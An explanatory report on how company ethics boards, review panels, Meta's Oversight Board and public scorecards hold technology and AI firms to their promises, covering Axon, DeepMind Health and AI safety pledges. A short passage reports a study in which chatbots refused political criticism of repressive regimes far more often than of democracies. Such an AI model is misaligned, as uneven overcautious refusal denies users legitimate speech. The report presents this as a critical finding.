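The board had eleven members in 2019, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the first members, and existing members suggested and ratified later ones. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited refused to join, some because they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements. About forty civil rights groups wrote to the new board in April 2018. They argued that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras ethical, and told the board it "must hold Axon to its word".

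Axon set out its commitments to the board in a set of operating principles. It would let the board discuss the pros and cons of any technology it was considering that carried substantial ethical risks, and it would discuss ethically troubling products with the board before launching them. It had no obligation to take the board's advice. Most of the other principles concerned information, such as how Axon's algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on.

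The board had very good access to Axon. Its members wrote in 2019 that the company had never failed to supply information they asked for, and employees with ethical concerns could take them to a designated board member. Axon's presentations took up so much of the early meetings, however, that members had little time to talk to each other.

In return, members could not discuss products in development. They could say what they liked about a technology once Axon made it public, but they had to keep the details of dropped products confidential. The board therefore couldn't normally reveal that it had stopped a bad product, which would have been the best evidence that it was useful. Axon did promise at the launch to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, and three came out between June 2019 and February 2021.

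Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some members declined the money or gave it away. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that organised the board's work. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

### Face recognition in 2019

The board began with face matching, which compares a face on camera with a database of known people. It chose three uses that it thought might be relatively uncontroversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. All three turned out to be complicated. For example, the first use could spare drivers a trip to the police station, but the board had no good figures on how often police made drivers go there.

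In June 2019 the board concluded that face matching was too unreliable to justify its use on body cameras. The board would not reconsider until the technology was far more accurate and performed equally well across races, genders and other groups, and even then it did not promise approval. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, and Axon agreed.

Sources differ on what Axon agreed to. MIT CSAIL (2019) quotes the company's public statement that it "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body-worn cameras", which sounds permanent but covers only commercial products. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, an overview of the board's history, describes a commitment that also covers development but holds "given the current state of the technology", so it lapses when the technology improves enough.

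Axon gave up little at the time with this decision, though former members and journalists often cite it as the board's main success. The company had told the board that nobody on its staff was working on face matching for a product, and body camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through a shift. Axon's licence plate reader is probably better evidence of the board's influence, because the company was bringing it to market. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* records that Axon agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations for the reader.

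### The Taser drone in 2022

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes what the board did over the following year. The board set aside uses such as crowd control and considered only cases in which approaching an armed person would endanger an officer. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police in that position often use a gun. The board then designed the most careful pilot it could. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, local legislators would have to authorise it, and Axon would have to be able to disable it if a police department misused it.

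In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against Axon running the pilot, even with all of those safeguards in place. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority agreed that the drone might save lives but did not trust the safeguards to work in practice. Police departments often fail to enforce their own policies. The country's departments, of which there are about 18,000, also vary widely in quality, and an officer dismissed by one can often find work at another.

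On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say that the company would develop the drone after all and present it as an answer to school shootings. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged the company to hold off. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced the plan anyway on Thursday 2 June, in a press release that mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in. The board had not yet had a chance to explain its vote to the company.

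Axon was free to ignore that vote. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members acknowledged that they had joined only as advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they accused the company of breaking its commitment to consult them. The board had discussed schools only briefly and had never evaluated a system of drones stationed in school buildings and guided by surveillance cameras.

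Axon may not have broken its promise to consult the board before a launch, since it gave the board some notice and Smith later described the school drone as "an idea, not a product". That defence is weak for the other promise, which applied as soon as Axon was considering a risky technology. The board had needed a year to assess a much narrower plan, so two days was hardly a real opportunity to discuss this one. But the principles set no minimum notice, so Axon could still argue that it had complied.

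The members resigned that weekend. Reuters' *Axon halts Taser drone work as some on ethics panel said to resign* (2022) reports that Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer on the board, said he and eight colleagues were leaving. Smith then announced on Sunday 5 June that Axon was pausing the project.

The board had twelve members at that point. Friedman and colleagues give that number, and it matches the total number of votes. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen, which appears to be a mistake, and some later accounts use the 2019 figure of eleven.

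### What the resignations achieved

The resignations probably caused the pause. Criticism had been heavy since Thursday, and Smith had spent part of Friday defending the drone on Reddit. He paused the project only after the news that most of his ethics board was leaving.

The resignations also showed outsiders that the problem went beyond a disagreement about drones. Nine people resigned but only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one supporter also left. One supporter who left was Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser, who told The Record (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*) that the school plan felt "fanciful". Friedman said board members had often come under attack for working with Axon at all. After the resignations, he received emails from civil liberties and racial justice advocates who thought the members had been right both to do the work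 and to stop.

The former members published their account of the deliberations in January 2023. They could do so partly because Smith had already announced the drone. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, so they included only product details that Axon had made public. If Smith had quietly told his engineers to carry on, the members could still have resigned, but they would have struggled to explain why.

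The effect on the drone was weaker. The same month the former members published their report, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, in July 2023. Axon was still exploring an armed drone at that point, although it said in its most recent annual report that it had shipped none to customers.

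By then the board could do nothing more about it. A mass resignation can be used only once, because members who resign can't threaten to do so again, and they lose their access to the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. By that argument, the threat to resign was most useful to the board before anyone carried it out. Smith either didn't believe the threat or thought the drone was worth the resignations. Staying through earlier rejections was reasonable for advisers, but it may have led him to expect the members to stay again.

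Axon also chose the board's successor. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on a limited number of products a year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon would not make the council's members available for interview or say directly whether they were advising on the drone. The old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

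A foundation that owned Axon shares submitted a shareholder proposal to end the drone project. It complained partly that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council either. Investors can at least file another proposal the following year.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. They were the first force in the world to do so, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Up to 50 officers were to wear the cameras for the rest of the month. While a camera was recording, the software compared faces in the footage with police mugshots. The officers received no alerts, and trained colleagues checked the possible matches later.

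Reports of the watch list's size differ because there were two lists. One had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent, armed or likely to escape. The other had 724 people with warrants for serious crimes. The Associated Press reported the combined total of 7,065 as about 7,000.

Diane McLeod, Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, objected that the Edmonton police had gone ahead without her approval. Her office received their privacy assessment on 2 December, the day before the cameras went live. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for a response. McLeod told the CBC that the law has no exception for pilot projects, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She also said that the trial might end before her review did. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had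 resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop", but neither Alberta's law nor its commissioner delayed the start of the Edmonton trial.

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. He wanted the company to publish its evaluations of the technology, and he thought neither police nor vendors should make such a decision without local legislators. Smith answered that the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, and that testing it outside the United States would help Axon work out the necessary safeguards.

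It is hard to say whether Axon broke its 2019 promise. If Axon promised not to commercialise face matching, a trial is not quite a sale, although companies seldom test products with customers unless they hope to sell them. If the promise depended on the state of the technology, someone has to decide whether the technology is now good enough. The board had asked for much better accuracy and equal performance across groups. Axon says accuracy has improved, but it also told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can affect accuracy more for people with darker skin, which makes it doubtful that performance is now equal across groups.

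The board was best placed to judge Axon's promise about cameras, and it had planned to revisit the question when the technology improved. But the dispute over drones had ended the board by 2025, so Axon could decide on its own that the time had come.

Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* names Corsight as the supplier of the matching software, after Axon had declined to identify the company. It also reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks in January, though it is unclear whether they got them. The chair of the city's police commission said it had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had not objected. A researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab argues that the trial had no legal basis, which the chair disputes. In April 2026 the police had not yet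 produced the report that the chair expects before any further step.

### Which design choices would have mattered

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the main choices a company faces: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process and resources, and whether its decisions are binding. Axon's experience suggests that some of these choices matter much more than others.

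Membership made little difference to what happened in 2022. Axon had largely shaped and paid for the board, which still voted two to one against a project that the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, cared about. More independent members could have voted no by a larger margin, but Smith could have ignored that too. Bad appointments can destroy a board, though. Google's external AI council lasted about a week in 2019, after employees and others objected to some of its members.

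The obvious remedy is to give boards binding power. A few panels, including DeepMind Health's review panel and Meta's Oversight Board, have had investigative or binding powers. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can agree by contract to follow an outside board's decisions and to pay a penalty if it doesn't, but they expect many companies to refuse. Smith gave a reason for refusing during his Reddit session, saying that the board existed to bring in people sceptical of the police, and that if it had governing rights he would have to balance it with people more favourable to the police. His argument has merit, because a company will choose its critics more cautiously if they can overrule it. If Axon's board had held binding power, Axon might have chosen members who would have voted for the drone.

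A power to delay avoids most of that problem. Suppose Axon had promised to give the board sixty days' notice before announcing any weapon or surveillance product. Smith would have kept the final decision, but he could not have announced the school drone nine days after the Uvalde shooting without plainly breaking his word. The board would have had time to point out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser, and that a drone can't open a classroom door, which Axon later suggested solving by cutting holes in the doors. After two months, Smith might well have dropped the idea himself.

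The board also needed the right to publish its advice without the company's agreement. Publication is a milder sanction than resignation, but a board can use it repeatedly. The members had few options between objecting privately and resigning. If they had been able to publish the 8–4 vote and their reasons within days, Smith would have had to announce the drone against a public recommendation, and the members might not have needed to leave.

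Legal form and funding matter more for the face recognition promise. Axon's board had outside members, but its published documents describe no legal entity separate from the company. Schuett and colleagues discuss boards that are separate organisations with a contract, and funding that a company commits several years ahead through a trust. Such a board could have replaced members who resigned and still existed in 2025 to say whether its conditions had been met. The company could decline to renew the contract, but it would have to do so openly.

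Reporting to Axon's directors might also have helped the ethics board. Its regular contacts were Smith and his staff, and Friedman thought the armed drone was one of Smith's "dreams". Unlike an advisory board, directors can overrule a chief executive, and they have reason to worry when he is about to lose most of his ethics advisers. Schuett and colleagues recommend that ethics boards communicate directly with directors, but warn that this does little good if the directors care mainly about profit.

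Few companies will offer all of this. But a company gives up much less by agreeing to notice and publication than by granting a veto, and prospective members can ask for those two terms before they join, while the company still needs their names for the board.

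## DeepMind Health's review panel and Meta's Oversight Board

Axon's ethics board could advise the company, and its members could resign, but the board couldn't investigate the company or overrule it. Two other technology companies each gave outsiders one of those stronger powers but kept the larger decisions for themselves. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the British AI company DeepMind, let a panel investigate whatever it liked and publish the results. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board and must carry out its rulings on individual posts.

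### How DeepMind Health's panel worked

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, launched its health business in February 2016. Its first product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff when blood tests suggest sudden kidney damage. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had already sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test the app. The transfer drew heavy criticism after *New Scientist* wrote about it in April 2016.

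DeepMind announced the review panel at the same time as DeepMind Health. DeepMind (2017) later said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", but the Science Media Centre, which briefs British journalists, dates the invitations to June 2016. The company may have had the idea before the criticism began and recruited the members afterwards.

DeepMind chose the panel's members, much as Axon chose its first board members. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked all nine himself. They included Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*; Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist; and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected chair. Suleyman had not worked with any of them before, and wrote that he wanted people who "could be angry and critical".

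The panel had far better terms than Axon's board. According to its first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They set their own agenda, and their only duty was to publish an annual report. They had £50,000 a year to run a secretariat and hire experts without asking DeepMind's permission. In the first year they spent £59,315, and DeepMind paid the difference. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

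The members at first worked unpaid to show their independence, but the workload made this hard to keep up. In 2018 they arranged to receive £6,157 a year each. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report, and accepted that a DeepMind executive would have the final say on new members. The notice period seems harmless, since DeepMind could use it to prepare a reply but not to stop publication. DeepMind's control over appointments was a bigger weakness, because a company that disliked its critics could wait for their terms to end and then decide who replaced them.

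### What the panel found

The panel hired a security firm, First Base Technologies, to spend two weeks examining the app, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its software. The firm found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the reports. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. It told him that it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

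The panel commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve on DeepMind's handling of the 1.6 million patient records. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides what happens to personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's instructions. The firm concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and it found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence or its contracts. Any remaining legal problem was the Royal Free's responsibility, and the panel declined to comment on it. In July 2017, a day or two before the panel's report came out, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

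The legal opinion held up, but it did not settle whether DeepMind should have accepted so many records without the patients' knowledge. That moral question doesn't depend on which organisation was the controller, and the panel itself had written that DeepMind should meet a higher standard than other companies because of its link to Google. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, likened the report to a suspect asking his mother for an alibi. The comparison is harsh, since the panel had paid for independent advice and the regulator reached the same conclusion. But DeepMind's own response to the regulator was in some ways more critical of the company than the panel's findings were. DeepMind admitted that it had thought of its work as technology for clinicians, not as something accountable to patients and the public, and said, "We got that wrong".

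The panel seems to have had more effect on how DeepMind dealt with patients. Its first report criticised the company for doing too little to engage the public, especially about its links with Google. A year later DeepMind had an online group of more than 50 patients and carers, and the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called engagement the most radically transformed area of the company's work. It still found faults, including that DeepMind paid the group in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which disadvantaged the poorest members most, and that the company had yet to explain its relationship with Google properly.

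In its second report, the panel set out twelve principles for health technology companies, covering areas such as privacy, evidence, competition and reasonable profit. The principles deliberately went beyond the law, and DeepMind agreed that the panel would judge it against them every year. DeepMind completed one self-assessment before the arrangement ended. The White House commitments of 2023 included no similar arrangement.

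### The promise about Google

Many people worried that Google would get hold of their medical records. According to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, Suleyman promised that patient data would at no stage be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind's website similarly said that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The hospital contracts already barred DeepMind from combining the records with Google's data for other purposes, but the promise was broader because it covered every purpose.

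In June 2018 the panel pointed out that a breast-screening project would use Google's cloud service. The panel did not think this put patients' data at risk, and noted that many large companies used the service because it was secure. But some people might think that DeepMind was already breaking its promise, so the panel asked the company to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

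The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel also asked what would stop Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, from ordering DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. A new chief executive might drop the promises too. The law would still apply, but much of the panel's attention was on commitments that went beyond it. The panel therefore recommended that the company look for ways to make those commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

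Dominic King, the former surgeon who led DeepMind Health, replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He stressed that hospitals had full control of their data under binding contracts, and promised to keep publishing those contracts. He didn't say what would stop Alphabet from overriding promises that had no legal force.

Five months after the panel raised the question, Alphabet reorganised the business. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 13 November 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, but didn't mention the panel. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind had confirmed the panel would end, at least in its existing form, because it focused too much on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business.

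That reason is weak, because the panel had written in June that its principles should apply across the world, and Google could have added members from other countries. Medical Device Network reports that Google announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its contracts with the National Health Service, as DeepMind had done. Huppert says that neither Google Health nor DeepMind's research side, which kept some of the medical work, has used an equivalent panel.

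The move seems to have broken Suleyman's promise as worded, although this is debatable. Once Streams belonged to Google, the patient data in it was associated with a Google product. Suleyman had also said in the same statement that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google, which was no longer true of the Streams team. Privacy advocates thought the transfer betrayed the public's trust, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*. On a narrower reading, Suleyman had promised only that nobody would link medical records to people's Google accounts or use them for Google's other business. Hassabis and colleagues said that patient data would remain under the hospitals' strict control, and Huppert, who had by then stepped down as chair, told reporters the same.

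The hospitals had more power over DeepMind Health's move to Google than the panel did. Google had to renegotiate their contracts and did not complete the transfer until September 2019. DeepMind (2019) said it had given its partners time to ask questions and choose whether to continue. ITPro reports that only one of the six hospital trusts involved, Yeovil in Somerset, declined, saying it did not need Streams. Yeovil could refuse because it was party to a contract, while the reviewers had no contract that would have let them insist on continuing their work under Google.

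Huppert calls the panel's overall record a "mixed bag". Its best feature, that members signed no confidentiality agreements, also caused one of its difficulties. Members had a right to know about anything inside DeepMind Health, but Alphabet could not tell them about its own plans, presumably including the plan to move the health team. Axon's board had the opposite problem, since its members learned about the Taser drone early but couldn't discuss it until the company did. A time limit on secrecy might help with both problems. Reviewers could agree to keep a plan confidential until the company announced it or a fixed period ended, whichever came first, and then publish what they liked.

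### Google's council of 2019

Four months after announcing the health team's move, Google set up an outside council of its own. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named the council's eight members on 26 March. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

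Two of the appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had protested against Google's work on military drone images, as MIT Technology Review reported. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had argued against protections for LGBTQ people. According to Common Dreams (2019), nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove her. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that one of the eight members quit within days. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

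Google may have wanted a range of political views, which is reasonable for a group advising on technology that almost everyone uses. But a council that cannot investigate or decide anything has little to offer except its members' reputations, so it is unlikely to survive an appointment that many people reject. DeepMind's panel could probably have coped better with a bad appointment, because readers could check its security audit and legal advice. The employees who signed the petition had no formal role in overseeing Google's ethics, but they got a result in just over a week, probably because Google depends on them.

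### Meta's binding rulings on posts

Meta's Oversight Board selected its first cases in October 2020. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, it reviews whether Meta's content decisions fit the company's own policies, values and human rights commitments. Part of its job is therefore to hold Meta to its own commitments. The Board can uphold or overturn Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta must comply.

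The Board issues three kinds of binding ruling. A standard decision follows an in-depth review and includes recommendations. An expedited decision follows a rapid review of a post that could have urgent real-world consequences. The Board issues a summary decision when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board has selected the case. Summary decisions suggest that scrutiny can work before the Board rules, since Meta sometimes corrects a mistake once it knows the Board will review it. They also suggest that similar mistakes go uncorrected in cases the Board never selects.

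In 2026 the Oversight Board overturned at least three of Meta's decisions about AI-generated videos. One video faked a British local politician's views on immigration, and the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* explains that the video should come down because it contained hate speech against refugees. Another was a sexualised video that users had reported. A third manipulated a young Muslim campaigner's likeness to bully her.

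The video of the campaigner was part of a viral series of similar posts across social media. The Board could order Meta to remove that video, but dealing with the whole series would require a better rule or better enforcement, which the Board can only recommend.

### Who decides whether Meta has followed the advice

Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) says that Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025. A response may be a refusal, so this figure does not show how often Meta took the advice. Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog's summary of the Board's own five-year report, reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations.

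If that is right, it is a high rate for advice that Meta is free to ignore. But the rate depends on what counts as implementing a recommendation, and Meta judges that for itself. For example, in the appendix to its report, Meta responded to a recommendation about publishing data on the restrictions it places on users by saying that, given the detail in the reports it already publishes for regulators, "we consider this recommendation complete". That may be fair. Outsiders can compare Meta's account with the Board's public tracker of its recommendations.

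A count also weights minor and major recommendations equally. A company could adopt every minor suggestion, refuse the few that would cost it money or lose it users, and still report a good percentage. The effects of particular recommendations are more informative. According to Mr Branding, the five-year report found that Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan, "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei"), rose by 29 per cent after the Board decided a case about protest content. Events in Iran may explain part of the rise, but it is at least a change in what people could post.

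The Board has had more trouble with Meta's rules on AI-generated content. On 10 March 2026 it called on Meta to improve its labels and do more to help users recognise deceptive AI content during conflicts. It made the case again in a later commentary, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. In September the Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise AI content that users report, according to the journalist Karissa Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. Meta can keep the rules that led it to leave deepfakes up, even if the Board continues to order it to take down individual ones.

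### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to each other's posts. It also loosened its rules on what people may say about subjects such as immigration and gender. These changes affected far more posts than the Board could review one by one.

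The Board's binding power did not cover these changes. It can decide whether a particular post should stay up, but it cannot order Meta to rehire its fact-checkers or restore a rule. Meta can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which is not binding, and it did so for part of the change. Meta had already adopted Community Notes in the United States, and the Board examined how expanding the program to other countries might affect human rights.

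The Board kept some power over individual posts after the changes because it also applies Meta's human rights commitments, which do not change each time the company edits its rules on speech. The case of the British politician shows that the Board was still willing to order the removal of hate speech about refugees more than a year after Meta relaxed its rules on immigration. However, those commitments are also Meta's own, and the company could weaken them if it wanted more lenient rulings.

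Meta could promise to seek an advisory opinion from the Oversight Board before any major change to its rules and to wait for the answer. This duty to consult, like the notice period that Axon's board lacked, would let the board review policy changes before they take effect, which it cannot do through appeals.

### The Board's move into AI

For its first five years, the Oversight Board heard appeals about posts but not about account penalties. Losing an account can hurt a user much more than losing a post, especially if the user runs a business through the account. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reports that the Board planned a pilot to review such penalties in 2026 and still hoped to work with companies other than Meta.

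The Board's co-chair Carozza has since written that it is expanding its work for Meta and the wider industry, with a particular focus on AI and young people (*What We’re Working on Next*, 2026). In May the Board was gathering comments for a paper on how companies should govern chatbots for teenagers (Oversight Board, *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds*, 2026). On 1 October it announced research on using language models to moderate social media (Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

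In July 2026 the Board published a study of AI models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused to produce political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The Board called this "censorship by proxy", because a government's restrictions on its own citizens can influence the answers people get elsewhere. It asked the companies to be more transparent and to uphold human rights standards.

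This work is useful, and the Board did not need any company's permission to do it, but all of it is research or advice. The Board's binding power covers Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, and four of the five companies in the July study have no such arrangement with it. It has no more power over those four than any other uninvited watchdog, although it is better known than most and has several years' experience judging a technology company against human rights standards.

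An AI developer could set up a board with binding powers, but Meta's example may not transfer well. Losing a case about one post does Meta little harm, because its users publish enormous numbers of posts and few affect its revenue. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and a ruling that stopped one could cost it a lot of money. It would probably be more willing to accept binding rulings on banned accounts or on questions its chatbot refused to answer. A board limited to those cases could rule often without ever deciding whether the company had tested its latest model as promised.

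## Public scorecards of AI companies' pledges

Nobody needs a company's permission to compare its promises with its record, just as Meta's Oversight Board didn't need permission to compare chatbots from five companies. Several research groups and campaigners now publish scorecards that grade multiple AI companies against the same criteria. The companies can't choose the graders, edit their reports or dissolve them. But the companies don't have to give the graders any information, so the graders rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

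### How an outside grader works

A grader first turns a vague promise into a question that can be answered. For example, the White House commitments include "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for this if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Several more companies would probably have passed if the grader had asked only whether a team existed.

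The grader then picks the companies, sets a cut-off date, collects documents and scores them. It must next decide how to combine the scores and how much of its working to publish. Any of these choices can raise or lower a company's standing even if its conduct stays the same.

Outsiders cannot verify some things, whatever method they use. They can read a company's policy on guarding its model weights, but they cannot test the security measures or tell whether staff follow a written procedure when a launch is running late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) states that its researchers cannot verify companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful.

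### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 signers, for a total of 480 answers. Two of the researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

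The scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues give an average of 52 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had more than fifteen months to publish something. The top six companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance partly to help its members meet such commitments.

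The worst result was on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, which the companies had not promised to publish except under the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. But for each question about weights, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the silent companies could probably say more without much risk.

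The public-evidence rule can also inflate companies' scores. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned those points because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

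A company graded this way can therefore do the opposite of what it promised and still keep its point, as long as it has published something that meets the scoring criteria. The method is good at finding promises that the public has no reason to believe were kept, but showing that a promise was broken takes evidence the company would rather not publish.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies do more of the work by publishing a report six months after making a commitment. The report would cover what they did about each part of the commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. That seems right, since the company has the evidence and chose to make the promise.

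### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Its evidence includes journalism, lawsuits and independent benchmarks, so a company can lose marks for its conduct as well as for failing to publish information. xAI, for example, failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

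Seven outside experts, most of them academics, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains. It published the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but kept their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers all thought a company mediocre or disagreed about it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released all 480 of their scores with reasons.

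The Institute also emailed the companies 35 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, the internal use of models and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, and Google DeepMind gave details of an unpublished whistleblowing policy. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the Index began. In Bovens's terms, the Institute could question the companies, but they had no obligation to answer.

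The table compares the summer grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In early December 2026, the institute still listed the summer edition as its latest.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
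| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | Not included | F | No |

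Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C on a score difference of 0.03, and one sentence of the summer report still lists it as a C+. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined. xAI's half-point drop is harder to attribute to chance.

### How four companies weakened their pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged, in different words, to hold back a model if they couldn't make it safe enough. In the summer Index's most important finding, the reviewers concluded that all four had since weakened or abandoned that pledge.

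Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). The pledge always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

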